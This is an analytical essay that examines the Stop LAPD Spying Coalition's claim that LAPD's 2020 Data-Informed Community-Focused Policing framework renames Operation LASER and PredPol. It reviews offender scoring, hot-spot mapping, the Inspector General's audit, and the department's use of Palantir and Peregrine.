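# The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's critique of Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing

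## The programs LAPD ended and the framework it announced

Predictive policing uses past records to decide which places or people police should watch. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) adopted it early and ran two such programs from 2011. Operation LASER marked out zones for extra policing and ranked individuals as "chronic offenders." PredPol, a commercial product, forecast where property crime would occur. LAPD ended LASER in April 2019 and PredPol in April 2020. That month it also announced a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing (DICFP). The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that had campaigned against both programs, argues that the framework is predictive policing under a new name.

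### The coalition and the oversight bodies

In *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says it began in 2011 with a campaign against Suspicious Activity Reporting, a national security program. The program let local police open secret intelligence files on people for conduct as ordinary as taking photographs in public. Hamid Khan, one of the founders, had earlier set up the South Asian Network, an immigrant rights organization. In the interview *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023), he describes months of conversations with unhoused people, day laborers and undocumented immigrants before the group went public. It was based in Skid Row, a poor district downtown.

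The coalition wants to abolish police surveillance and opposes attempts to regulate it. Khan calls reform "one of our biggest enemies" because auditing and oversight let police present the same violence as accountable. Much of the group's evidence comes from public records requests, including one for the grant proposal behind LAPD's predictive work. The group also sued the city for more records on LASER.

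LAPD answers to the Board of Police Commissioners, a five-member civilian board known as the Police Commission. The Commission's Inspector General audits the department and recommends changes.

### Operation LASER

LASER stood for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. LAPD designed it with the consulting firm Justice & Security Strategies, using about $900,000 in federal grants, and launched it in September 2011 in Newton, one of the department's 21 geographic Areas. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, the designers compared the program to laser surgery, in which a doctor "uses modern technology to remove tumors." Police would identify a neighborhood's violent repeat offenders and extract them with little disturbance to anyone else.

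To set the first zones, analysts mapped six years of Newton's gun-related crimes, arrests and calls for service and found five clusters. LASER had reached 16 Areas by 2018. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes the later procedure. An analyst loaded violent and gun-related incidents into software that mapped their density, then drew a box over the densest parts, preferring busy commercial streets. The Area's commanding officer could accept, reject or resize the box. Staff then entered the zone in Palantir, software that lets police search and link records from many databases at once, and kept it in force for at least nine months.

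Inside a zone, officers looked for "anchor points," places such as liquor stores or parking lots that they connected with the crime there. Between radio calls, they spent time in the zone so that people would see them. LAPD called this time "dosage" and measured it mainly with location devices in patrol cars.

The selection of people ran separately. Analysts read each day's arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards, which are records officers make of people they stop or question, whether or not an arrest follows. Anyone who drew the analysts' attention in connection with guns or violence got a score:

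- five points for gang membership;
- five for being on parole or probation;
- five for any prior arrest with a handgun;
- five for any violent crime on the person's record;
- one for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years.

In 2017 LAPD changed the violence and gun criteria to give a person five points for each violent crime arrest and each gun incident of the past two years. It designated the 12 highest scorers in each Area as chronic offenders. An analyst used Palantir to produce a bulletin on each one, with a photograph, address, vehicles, arrest history and recent police contacts, for officers to read at roll call or in their cars. The commanding officer then assigned a unit to follow up, which might send the person a letter, check for warrants, check compliance with parole or probation, or knock on the door.

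The approved bulletin carried a warning that a listing was not in itself grounds to detain or arrest anyone. Deputy Chief Dennis Kato similarly told WOSU (2018), a public broadcaster, that officers should pay attention to a chronic offender they see on the street, but stop the person only if they have a lawful reason. LAPD's written guidance was looser. It told officers that they "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate," and that stops should be legal "in many situations." The Inspector General asked LAPD to change the guidance to say that stops should be legal in all situations.

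According to the National Academies, LAPD added the single point for a police contact because the original formula produced too many names to be useful. The point left the scoring open to a charge of circularity, because a bulletin sent officers toward a person, a stop could produce a new card, and a new card could raise the score. Kato told The Intercept (2018) that people came off the list if police did not stop them, and conceded, "I don't think it's an ideal system." LAPD staff told the Inspector General that a contact counted as "quality" only if the card described an incident with a gun. That rule would have made the scoring considerably less circular, but none of the documents LAPD handed over contained it.

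### PredPol

PredPol made forecasts only about places. The software used the type, location and time of each crime in ten years of data to mark boxes of about 500 by 500 feet where it forecast crime over the next 12 hours. LAPD began using it in the Foothill Area in 2011 and by 2019 was applying it to vehicle theft and to burglary and theft from vehicles. Officers who were not answering calls drove to the boxes to be visible there.

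A UCLA professor developed PredPol with LAPD, the Los Angeles Times reported in *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019). Architecture of Surveillance's *Predpol*, part of an online guide that gives the coalition's view, identifies the professor as Jeffrey Brantingham. Some press accounts wrongly treat PredPol as a Palantir product, possibly because LAPD used a Palantir dashboard to track the hours its officers spent in PredPol boxes.

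LAPD's leaders stressed that the software held no information about individuals. In a segregated city, though, choosing which places to police can also determine which people are policed. The Markup and Gizmodo analyzed predictions from 2018 to 2020 for more than three dozen police departments, including LAPD, and found that the software concentrated on the blocks with the most poor residents and people of color. The Inspector General cited an earlier randomized trial, conducted partly in Los Angeles, that found no significant change in the proportion of minority people among those arrested. But that trial compared PredPol with hot spots that human analysts had picked, and both methods may have sent officers to the same neighborhoods.

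### The Inspector General's review

In May 2018 the coalition published a critical report on LAPD's predictive policing and requested an audit, although it distrusted audits. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, the Police Commission held a special meeting in July and ordered the review on August 14, following the coalition's request. The Inspector General's staff read the program documents, visited eight Areas, and analyzed the chronic offender database, the surviving bulletins, and the dosage records. They published their findings on March 12, 2019.

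The eight Areas ran different programs under one name. Two did not use the point system. Five took informal referrals from officers in the field, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. One Area told patrol officers to try to contact its chronic offenders every day, while two did no follow-up. The database held 637 people when LAPD suspended it, but detailed scores existed for only 255 of them. Of those 255, 44 percent had at most one violent crime arrest, and about half had no gun-related arrest.

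The Inspector General looked up the race of the 233 people then marked active, because the database did not record it. About 53 percent were Latino, 31 percent Black and 15 percent white, roughly the same proportions as among people LAPD had arrested for serious violent crimes since 2012. Arrests reflect where police look as well as who commits crimes, so this similarity does not show that the list or the arrests were fair.

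In *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition writes that a fifth of the people LAPD labeled chronic offenders had no prior arrests or police contact, and that nearly half were Black in a city where Black people are less than a tenth of the population. The essay cites no source for either figure. The first may come from the Inspector General's review, which found that 112 people in the database, or 18 percent, had zero points. If so, the coalition misread it, because the Inspector General attributed the zeros to Areas that apparently never did the scoring, and a blank score doesn't show whether a person had prior arrests or police contact.

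The second figure conflicts with the review's 31 percent, though the two may cover different groups. The coalition's figure could be right for the whole database only if more than half of the 403 inactive people were Black, and the Inspector General did not look up their race. Even at 31 percent, the Black share of the active list was more than three times the coalition's figure for the Black share of the population.

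The effect of being listed is also uncertain. Almost 30 percent of the people in the database had no recorded follow-up, and when officers did look for someone, they usually failed to find the person. The Inspector General concluded that the direct impact on most of the people listed seemed limited, but could not tell, for about half of the recorded entries, whether they were related to LASER.

LASER's designers had claimed clear success in reducing crime. Their study of Newton found about 5.4 fewer serious violent crimes a month after the launch and a faster fall in homicides, with no such pattern in 18 other Areas. The fall in gun crime, the program's main target, was not statistically significant. The Inspector General knew of no later study at Newton or elsewhere.

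LAPD's newer records were inconclusive. Parked, unoccupied cars accounted for 51 percent of the dosage hours in 2018, and three Areas had zones that included a police facility, so cars parked there counted as patrol. Violent crime fell 5 percent inside the zones that year and 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven Areas and the same or worse in six.

PredPol's records were also unreliable. For the Devonshire Area in 2018, Palantir showed 3,877 hours of PredPol patrol, while PredPol's own system showed 901. About 74 percent of visits to the boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, which suggests that most were cars driving past. The Inspector General declined to draw conclusions about either program's effect because there was no reliable measure of what officers had done and no way to separate it from other influences on crime rates.

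### How the programs ended

LAPD dismantled LASER in stages. It stopped issuing the chronic offender lists in August 2018 but did not tell the public until March 2019. On April 5, 2019, Chief Michel Moore told the commissioners in a memo that officers would stop using the bulletins and return to methods such as tracking people on parole, Courthouse News reported. Moore referred to concerns over "whether or not it truly was fair or unbiased" in remarks quoted in ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*. He still wanted to analyze hot spots in some form.

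LAPD ended the zones a few days later. Its spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, called the data "inconsistent" and said the department still planned to use data tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The coalition takes credit for the outcome, and it has a good case here because LAPD acted on the findings of a review the coalition had requested.

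LAPD kept using PredPol for another year. In October 2019 the Commission voted 3–0 to accept changes to the program, including a new unit to oversee data-driven strategies and periodic reports on the people and places those strategies targeted. Khan told the meeting, "There is no kinder, gentler predictive policing system." He had also sent the commissioners a letter in which more than 400 academics rejected the software.

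LAPD ended its use of PredPol in a memo dated April 15, 2020, which stated that the city's financial crisis and the pandemic had frozen new contracts and that LAPD would "immediately discontinue the use of PredPol." BuzzFeed News either obtained the memo or saw it quoted in LAPD's announcement.

Moore explained the decision in terms of cost. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), repeating the Los Angeles Times, quoted him citing "cost projections of hundreds of thousands of dollars", money he said the department needed for more central activities. A year earlier, the Inspector General had noted that LAPD was getting the software free. Both statements can be true, since the nine-year agreement was running out and Moore was speaking of future costs.

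Khan told BuzzFeed News that the decision was "clearly the community rising up." The budget crisis explains the timing well, and LAPD conceded nothing to its critics in its statements that month. Still, an audit had found no proof that PredPol worked, which made it easy to cut. Moore also said that LAPD's crime analysts had similar tools and methods that could do the job for now, so ending the contract saved money on a vendor but did not commit LAPD to giving up forecasts.

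### The April 2020 framework

LAPD announced DICFP the same month. In the department's guidebook, *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department*, Hackman, Medina and colleagues (2021) give it three goals:

- to increase trust between the police and the public;
- to reduce crime, including gun and gang-related crime;
- to assist victims of crime, including residents, businesses and people vulnerable to crime and disorder.

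The LAPD concedes that strategies that rely only on "proactive suppression" often leave neighborhoods feeling over-policed, and it promises to hold commanders as accountable for public sentiment as for crime figures.

DICFP was not a hurried substitute for PredPol, although the coalition emphasizes its timing. By July 2020, when the coalition was writing to the Police Commission against the new framework, LAPD had been working toward something similar for at least a year. Before March 2019, it told the Inspector General it intended to adopt "precision policing," a mix of intensive crime analysis and neighborhood engagement. In October 2019, Assistant Chief Robert Arcos, whom the guidebook lists among its editors, promised the commissioners a manual within weeks and spoke of a "community focus." LAPD also told CBS News, before it gave up PredPol, that it was moving to such a model.

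The longer history supports the coalition's argument better than the closeness of the dates does. Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing* presents the framework as a response to the end of LASER, with many of the same elements "renamed and reorganized." Hackman and colleagues themselves trace the approach to data-driven strategies that LAPD began in 2009 with money from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, and credit it with a decade of falling crime. LASER's research phase also began in 2009, with a grant from the same agency.

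## How the new framework chooses places and people

The guidebook divides police work under DICFP into places and people. Hackman and colleagues reason that a crime needs both, so LAPD can prevent it by removing either one. LASER also focused on both. Its evaluators credited its results partly to the combined focus on chronic offenders and chronic locations, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*. The disagreement is over how LAPD now chooses the places and people.

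### Places

The framework's main geographic unit is the Neighborhood Engagement Area. Each of LAPD's 21 Areas has an analysis office, called an area intelligence center, that uses crime and other data to choose these neighborhoods. Hackman and colleagues give two tests for choosing them. In their list of objectives, a Neighborhood Engagement Area is a neighborhood that had crime and "low community engagement" in the last year, but in their chapter on responses, it is a location where crime rose over the past year. They set no threshold for either test, no maximum size for an area and no expiry date for the designation.

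Officers then follow a method called SARA, for scanning, analysis, response and assessment. A captain first sends an officer or a team to note features of the street such as trash, graffiti, encampments, loitering, lighting and cameras. Analysts compare those notes with crime reports to identify what makes crime easier there, and the response should fit what they find. In one example, analysts trace graffiti to a dark alley across from a skate park. The team gets the city to install lights, helps neighbors put up cameras, and changes the park's exit so skaters leave by the main street. Finally, analysts check crime reports and calls for service, ask residents whether they are satisfied, and decide with the residents whether to continue.

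The new framework keeps the zone but has a looser test for choosing one and puts more emphasis on remedies other than patrol. PredPol sent officers to a box without any account of why crime happened there, but LASER did include such analysis. The Bureau of Justice Assistance noted that LASER's designers also used SARA, and LAPD's materials for LASER zones suggested evictions, permit changes and changes to a site's design. LASER zones covered the densest clusters of violent and gun crime, whereas a quiet neighborhood with a run of burglaries could become a Neighborhood Engagement Area. LAPD still uses location data to check that officers spend "adequate time" in focus areas.

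The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition objects that officers treat signs of poverty as signs of disorder. In its *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020), the coalition argues that LAPD links disorder with weak "collective efficacy," meaning neighbors' trust in one another and willingness to step in, and then sends more police. It cites a study in Miami-Dade County, Florida, by LASER's consultants, which rated older homeowners above renters and people on income assistance.

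The Florida study isn't LAPD policy, and in the guidebook's sequence, officers look for trash and encampments only after analysts have chosen the place. But the "low community engagement" criterion lets analysts consider a factor other than crime, and Hackman and colleagues don't explain how to measure it. LAPD argues that the method makes police use engagement more than enforcement, but the teams can include narcotics and gang units, and surveillance and arrests are still possible responses.

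DICFP directs enforcement at smaller places, which LAPD calls "micro-geographic locations." Each is one or two street segments, on blocks of 500 to 1,000 feet, that include a bar, a liquor store, a bus stop or a high-crime corner. LAPD expects concentrated patrols to convince would-be offenders that police will catch them, and says the small area keeps neighborhoods from feeling over-policed. The coalition considers these places hot spots under a new term. It is right about the practice, since PredPol's boxes were of similar size and liquor stores were typical LASER anchor points, but the guidebook still uses the term "crime hotspots" too. The pace has changed more than the target. PredPol issued new boxes for every 12 hours, while DICFP makes a street segment a project with a timeline and a weekly review.

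Analysts find hot spots with heat maps or with a technique called kernel density estimation. The software spreads each recorded crime over the streets around it, gives the nearest streets the most weight, and adds up the overlapping values. For *n* crimes at points *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the density at a point *x* is

f(x) = (1/nh²) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

where *K* is the function that spreads each crime and *h* sets how far it spreads. A large *h* gives broad zones and a small one gives tight clusters. LASER's analysts drew their zones from density maps too, using the same two programs, ArcGIS and LAPD's Crime Analysis Mapping System, as LAPD Architecture of Surveillance's *Operation LASER* explains.

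Unlike PredPol, the formula does not forecast crime. But a commander who uses the map to place tomorrow's patrols assumes that the pattern will hold. LAPD also expects commanders to anticipate increases in crime. Analysts look for seasonal trends, and the department's South Bureau adds an evening supervisor in summer because violent crime there usually rises. Hackman and colleagues also mention "algorithm-generated density maps for property crimes" without naming the algorithm. The phrase could be left over from PredPol, or it could describe ordinary density maps.

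LAPD promises to focus on "only the following four data elements" in this analysis: the type of incident, its location, its date and time, and the day of the week. But the list has a fifth entry for "any other necessary elements for investigations or operations," such as suspect or vehicle information. This may be a copying error, since the same words end a longer list earlier in the chapter, but as written it removes the limit. PredPol used only the type, place and time of crimes, so LAPD's rules now allow more data than PredPol used.

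The coalition objects to all of these maps, arguing that location is a proxy for race and class and that police records reflect past decisions about whom to police. LAPD answers that the data start with the public, who made more than a million calls for service in 2018. This is partly right, because victims' reports depend less on where officers patrol than do arrests, which LASER's maps included. But reports still depend on who calls the police and about what, and the calls LAPD analyzes include complaints about disturbances, drugs and prostitution. Staff at area intelligence centers also use arrest reports and field interview cards to plan patrols.

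### People

The guidebook's "offender-based programs" start with people on parole, probation, or post-release community supervision, under which counties supervise some people leaving state prison. Each Area identifies those whose offense was violent or was a property crime "of significant concern to that command." To decide who needs extra supervision, it considers each person's risk status from the county, type of offense, and any match with descriptions of suspects. LAPD and state and county agencies then check whether the person is obeying the terms of release.

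In an example from Hackman and colleagues, an Area with a surge in vehicle thefts should look for people with convictions for taking vehicles who live there or whose last known address is there. Officers should then carry out "specific, timely" probation or parole checks on them. The example requires only an old conviction and a local address, and nothing in it connects these people with the new thefts.

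| | LASER's chronic offenders | DICFP's offender-based programs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Anyone analysts noticed in connection with guns or violence | People under supervision for a violent crime or certain property crimes |
| How LAPD ranks them | Its own points score | County risk status, type of offense and suspect descriptions |
| Police contacts | One point each | Not a listed criterion |
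| Number of people | 12 in each Area, plus reserves | No set number |
| Main follow-up | Letters, door knocks, warrant and compliance checks | Compliance checks |

The coalition calls this a reorganization of the chronic offender program that puts the same people under suspicion again. It also writes that LAPD will gather information on everyone under supervision and anyone with a previous conviction, and then target them. The coalition bases this claim on an October 2019 report to the Police Commission, not on the guidebook, whose rule is narrower.

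LAPD removed the parts of LASER that were hardest to defend. It no longer counts gang membership or police contacts, and no Area has to fill a list of 12 people. The new rule is close to the Inspector General's 2019 suggestion to focus exclusively on high-risk people on parole or probation whose terms allow searches. It also matches Chief Moore's promise, in an April 2019 memo, to return to tracking people on parole.

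LAPD fell short of the Inspector General's advice in other respects. It had told the Inspector General that a revised program would cover only people with a history of serious violent crime, but the guidebook also covers property offenders and uses car theft as its main example. The Inspector General also wanted LAPD to tell people they had been selected, let them appeal, and limit how often officers could contact them. Hackman and colleagues offer much less protection. LAPD will verify an entry in a warrant, parole or probation database if someone contests an enforcement action based on it.

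The scoring has also changed less than it seems, because LAPD has replaced its own score with a county risk status, an official estimate of how likely someone is to reoffend. Such estimates normally draw on the person's record, and the Police Commission does not oversee the agency that produces this one. The new framework covers a narrower group than LASER did, but its members have less legal protection, because people on parole in California, and many on probation, must accept searches without a warrant.

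This part of DICFP is best described as something LAPD kept from LASER, since LASER already counted parole or probation toward a person's score.

### The research LAPD cites

The coalition also criticizes the guidebook's footnotes, saying that the "recent" research on small places dates from 2011 or earlier and that the researchers consulted two people connected with LASER and PredPol, Craig Uchida and George Tita. The complaint about consultation fits one source, a 2012 review of hot spot studies by Anthony Braga and colleagues. But reviewers commonly ask specialists whether they have missed any studies, so the consultation is weak evidence of bias.

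The complaint does not apply to the guidebook's other main source, *Proactive Policing*, which the National Academies published in 2018. The coalition may have read a different edition of the guidebook. Its letter cites page 8 for the definition of collective efficacy, which is on page 22 of another copy.

*Proactive Policing* supports part of LAPD's case. The National Academies' committee found strong evidence that hot spot policing reduces crime in the short term without simply moving it to nearby streets. It found no comparable evidence about long-term or citywide effects. In the short term, place-based policing rarely damaged or improved residents' opinion of the police. The committee also expected large racial disparities in police encounters wherever officers target high-risk people or places, and could not determine how much of the disparity was due to bias. LAPD can therefore cite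 the report to support its claim that patrols at small places deter crime, but the report gives much weaker support for the claim that these patrols keep residents from feeling over-policed.

The coalition is right about the research on people. Hackman and colleagues write that "targeted supervision" has a significant effect on crime rates, and cite a 2018 study of recidivism by Mariel Alper, Matthew Durose and Joshua Markman of the Bureau of Justice Statistics. That study counted later arrests among people released from prisons in 30 states in 2005. About 68 percent were arrested within three years and 83 percent within nine. The researchers did not test any form of police supervision. The guidebook also presents their figure as the share who "will reoffend," but an arrest does not prove that someone committed an offense, and, as the coalition points out, police are more likely to arrest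 people they watch closely.

LAPD's own footnotes cite better evidence from the National Academies' committee, which found consistent reductions in crime from focused deterrence. In these programs, police and community figures warn selected people about the consequences of further violence and offer them help. The guidebook mentions such programs, but its car theft example includes only the checks.

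### Displacement and the hot spots around Skid Row

In its report *Automating Banishment* (November 2021), the coalition argues that place-based policing helps to remove poor and Black residents from land that developers want. More than two dozen people worked on the report for 15 months, according to an announcement on the Western Regional Advocacy Project's website, also titled *Automating Banishment* (2021). They used hundreds of LAPD documents, including mission sheets, patrol maps, crime analysis reports and emails. According to Melendez's *Building Power Against the Stalker State*, the report concentrates on Skid Row and South Central and covers LASER, PredPol and a city program against nuisance properties.

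In the introduction, which Black Agenda Report reprinted as *Automating Banishment* (2022), the coalition argues that policing sometimes drives people out and sometimes contains them to keep them away from areas that police want to secure for gentrification. It calls LAPD an enforcement arm of landlords and developers.

The research grew out of an inquiry into whether algorithmic hot spots had played a role in the death of Charley Keunang, a Skid Row resident whom LAPD officers shot in 2015. In a study published in 2019, the coalition examined hot spot data that LAPD used in 2015 and 2018 and found hot spots around the borders of Skid Row but none inside. The coalition concludes that police made themselves visible at the borders to show residents where they were supposed to stay, in effect quarantining the district.

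Forecasts of car crime could be a more ordinary explanation for the map. LASER did not reach Central Area, which includes Skid Row, until 2018, so PredPol probably produced at least the 2015 hot spots. By 2019 LAPD was using PredPol only for thefts of and from vehicles. Few people in Skid Row own cars, so forecasts of car crime would fall on the streets around it. Patrols placed for car crime could still make residents feel confined. To show that LAPD intended to create a border, the coalition would need evidence of why officers chose those locations or what they did there.

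Skid Row is an empty space on the map, but police did not leave it alone. According to LAPD Architecture of Surveillance, it was the first target of LAPD's Safer Cities Initiative, which began in 2006 and used "broken windows" policing, meaning strict enforcement against minor disorder. *Policing the Homeless*, an evaluation of that program, compared eight years of crime data from the police division that includes Skid Row with data from four neighboring divisions. It found that crime fell and did not simply move next door. The displacement argument needs this kind of comparison, but the evaluation measured crime, so residents could have left in large numbers without affecting the result.

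Records of LASER's anchor points give the argument limited support. LAPD itself linked hot spots to removal by listing eviction among its possible strategies. But the Inspector General examined 766 recorded activities at anchor points and found that most were patrols and that evictions generally did not appear. The records were incomplete, with none for two of the Areas using LASER, and a landlord or another city agency could have evicted someone without LAPD recording it.

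Documents like these can show where police planned to go and how they described the people there, but not that patrols caused residents to leave, because rising rents and new construction may have driven people out of the same neighborhoods. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) similarly could not establish whether a PredPol forecast had led to any particular stop or arrest. The coalition's evidence also concerns LASER and PredPol rather than DICFP. Testing the argument against DICFP would require a record of Neighborhood Engagement Areas and a comparison of evictions there with evictions in similar places that LAPD did not select.

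### Three meanings of predictive policing

Whether LAPD renamed predictive policing depends on what the term covers. If it means software that forecasts crime, LAPD ended it when it stopped using PredPol, and the rebranding claim fails unless the unnamed algorithm for property crime was also making forecasts. That definition is awkward for the coalition because it also excludes LASER's zones, which analysts drew by hand over density maps. But dropping the software may not have changed much on the street. The National Academies' committee found it hard to distinguish what police do under predictive policing from what they do under hot spot policing at small places.

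If the term means scoring individuals, the claim is partly right. LAPD abolished its point system but still uses the county's risk status to help decide whom to check.

The claim that DICFP is predictive policing under a new name is strongest if predictive policing means any use of past records to direct police. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition comes close to this definition when it says the old programs gathered data to select people and places for "extreme policing." DICFP selects both. But LAPD also did this with the crime maps and statistics it used before LASER, which makes it harder to say that the department renamed something in 2020. The coalition accepts much of this. Its page about DICFP, LAPD Architecture of Surveillance, describes the framework's intentions as "the same as all policing."

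Journalists have made stronger and weaker versions of the charge. The Center for Health Journalism's *A new look at the intersection of predictive policing, poverty and stress* says LAPD "quickly" repackaged the old programs. Bhuiyan (2021), in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, makes the weaker claim that the new effort shares many of their flaws. Bhuiyan's claim fits the guidebook better, since a new program can share flaws with earlier ones without being the same program.

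LAPD's own account makes it hard to defend the claim that the new approach broke with LASER and PredPol. Hackman and colleagues credit the approach with a decade of falling crime, counting from 2009, and that decade includes all of LASER and most of PredPol. LAPD can't credit the approach with those results and also present it as new in 2020.

In LAPD's *100 Day Report* (2022), which covers Moore's first months as chief in 2018, the department said it was constantly reviewing its "Data Driven and Smart Policing Strategies." The chief's foreword to the guidebook repeats the sentence almost unchanged, with "data-informed" in place of "Data Driven."

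## Palantir and the other data systems that stayed

PredPol supplied one of the maps in a daily routine that LAPD kept. Each weekday, analysts still turn records into maps that commanders use to place patrols. DICFP standardized this routine across the city and assigned it to area intelligence centers and bureau operations centers. Staff at these centers were still using Palantir in 2020.

### From a crime report to a patrol

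When an officer takes a crime report, one copy goes to detectives and another to the area intelligence center. The center also receives arrest reports, field interview cards and news from roll calls, and its staff review new documents daily. Hackman and colleagues call it the "hub" of information in an Area. It combines an older office of analysts who mapped crime with another of officers who planned "missions," or assignments to patrol a particular place.

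The staff begin the morning with a map of the week's crimes so far. At a briefing, they and the Area's commanders discuss crime patterns, weekly goals and the day's missions. Meanwhile the bureau operations center, which opens at 6 a.m., draws its own maps, counts the officers available in each Area, and compares recent crime with the goals and with crime in the same week a year earlier.

At 11 a.m. the bureau's commanders hold a conference call, and a commanding officer from each Area reports on crime there. The operations center can then send an Area extra officers, including some from the Metropolitan Division, a citywide unit. An Area that gets them must submit a "mission packet" by 1 p.m., which names the place to patrol and lists recent crimes, wanted suspects, stolen cars and community events. The operations center checks the packet, passes it to the officers, and sends every Area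 a sheet of the day's missions.

Crime goals help decide where the missions go. The operations center sets a weekly goal for each type of crime by dividing the annual goal by 52. Suppose an Area aims for no more than 1,040 vehicle thefts in a year:

1,040 ÷ 52 = 20 thefts a week

If people report 26 thefts in a week, the Area is six over its goal. LAPD tells commanders to choose mission locations based on which crimes are over or near their goals, so the captain would look for streets where the thefts cluster and send officers there. By Tuesday morning, the Area must also send the operations center a written explanation and a plan for meeting the goal the following week. Commanders answer for crime at Compstat, LAPD's performance meetings, and the results can affect their promotion.

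A weekly goal is a poor test of whether crime has risen. If thefts occurred at random and averaged exactly 20 a week, the Area would still exceed its weekly goal about 44 percent of the time, or 23 weeks a year. Dividing by 52 also ignores the summer increase that LAPD expects in South Bureau. And after a week with 26 thefts, the next week would usually have fewer even if police did nothing, so the extra patrols would often seem to have worked.

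### What Palantir added

Hackman and colleagues list Palantir both as a platform for analysis and as a tool for investigative searches. The other search tools include the gang database CalGangs, the parole database ParoleLEADS, and the commercial service LexisNexis. Analysts made the daily maps and crime briefings with other software, so the cycle could run without Palantir. Palantir was probably more useful for finding the people and vehicles in a mission packet. LASER's analysts had used it in a similar way to prepare bulletins on chronic offenders.

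The sociologist Sarah Brayne watched LAPD use Palantir's software during fieldwork that began in 2013. According to The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), a Palantir engineer showed Brayne a search for a hypothetical man of average build in a black four-door sedan. The engineer narrowed 140 million records to 2 million, then 160,000, then 13 people, and checked which of them had arrest records. To do so, he assumed that the car dated from 2002 to 2005 and that the man was heavy-set, although the description said average build. The engineer said "I don't know" when Brayne asked what would happen if the search picked out the wrong person.

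A wrong guess at any step could remove the right man from the list, and the remaining 13 names would look just as precise. The final check for past arrests also directs attention to people police have arrested, whatever the reason.

Officers could also set an alert to learn when someone's profile changed. One captain told Brayne that the aim was to get people "in the system," in the hope that the information would help solve a later crime. But a sergeant said of LAPD's data analysis infrastructure, "Looks bitching, but it's worthless." Still, the news site Inverse counted nearly 5,000 Palantir accounts at LAPD, enough for more than half of the force.

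### The move to Peregrine

LAPD now uses a different product, Peregrine, for much of this work. In a letter to the Police Commission, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2025) writes that LAPD began talks with the company in 2023 about replacing Palantir and signed a contract in July 2024. The coalition says the data LAPD agreed to put into the system includes field interview cards, traffic stops, crime reports, witness interviews and body camera video.

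The contract, LAPD's *Real-Time Decision and Operations Management Platform for Public Safety Agencies* (2024), allows payments of up to $2,793,750. LAPD skipped competitive bidding and paid with part of a state grant for fighting organized retail theft. The agreement ends on December 31, 2026, according to the contract text, or May 1, 2027, according to the city's cover sheet. LAPD will soon have to extend it or replace the software.

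LAPD already uses Peregrine for much more than retail theft. *Los Angeles Police Department* (Swanston, 2025), an article on Peregrine's website, reports that LAPD runs its Compstat briefings on the software, with standard dashboards for all 21 Areas. LAPD trained more than 1,000 users in about six weeks, and its staff performed more than 640,000 "actions" in Peregrine in August 2025. These are the vendor's figures, and the article does not define an action, but it quotes named LAPD analysts on how they use the system.

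The best official evidence is the Los Angeles Police Commission's *2022 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* (2026), which includes a report from the chief that the commissioners approved on June 9. The report states, "Currently, the LAPD uses Peregrine as an overarching integration platform." In it, the chief asks to spend up to $500,000 of a federal grant on a system that would combine body camera and in-car video and let users search it for words. The grant papers list Justice & Security Strategies, the consulting firm that helped design LASER, among the advisers LAPD has worked with on the project, but nothing in the papers suggests a return to LASER's scoring.

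It is unclear whether any LAPD unit still uses Palantir. The coalition says Peregrine replaced it, but the chief's report does not mention Palantir. LAPD records may also remain in Palantir through the Joint Regional Intelligence Center, the area's fusion center, where federal, state and local agencies pool information. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Statement of Work for Defense and Law Enforcement Solution* (2025), part of an October tender, describes Palantir's Gotham software as the center's current system. The county wanted a replacement that more than 60 agencies could use and required the new vendor to preserve all existing data.

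In July 2020 the coalition demanded that the Police Commission cancel the Palantir contract. LAPD may since have dropped Palantir, but it still does the same kind of data analysis. Firstenberg (2026) reports in *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* that Peregrine co-founder Nick Noone spent more than five years at Palantir. Firstenberg also compares the two companies' business models, noting that Peregrine sells to cities instead of the federal government.

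Both products depend on the records LAPD puts into them. The department's records and dispatch systems run on another product, PremierOne. On the same day in June 2026, the Police Commission approved a report recommending a ten-year support agreement for PremierOne, according to the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer's *Analysis of Proposed Contract* (2026). The agreement would run through 2034 and cost up to $50.9 million, about 18 times the maximum for Peregrine.

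### Local fusion centers

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition calls the area intelligence centers and bureau operations centers "mini fusion centers." It cites a U.S. Senate subcommittee report that found much of the intelligence from fusion centers useless or unrelated to terrorism.

The comparison fits some of the work at area intelligence centers, where staff combine records from many sources, share them with outside police agencies, and monitor social media to help detectives. But the staff are LAPD's own employees, and most of their work concerns local crime. The Senate's complaint about poor terrorism intelligence is weak evidence about whether a map of burglaries is accurate.

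The coalition's case is stronger when it traces where the data goes. In its 2025 letter, it explains that officers can fill out field interview cards on a phone or tablet, and the cards go straight to the records system. That system connects with regional and federal databases, some of which immigration agents can search. The connections make wider sharing possible, but they do not show which cards, if any, reach a federal agency.

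### Field interview cards

A card can record a person's address, tattoos, clothing, companions, social media accounts and supposed gang ties. Brayne noticed that officers often listed whoever was with the person they stopped, so someone could enter the system just by being there.

The coalition argues that these records are unreliable, pointing to a 2020 scandal over officers who falsified cards. Its July 2020 letter mentions the scandal, and the 2025 letter cites Los Angeles Times coverage from May 2020 of officers in an LAPD division framing people as gang members. The scandal shows that officers could put false information into the system, but not how many cards were false, and the coalition gives no error rate.

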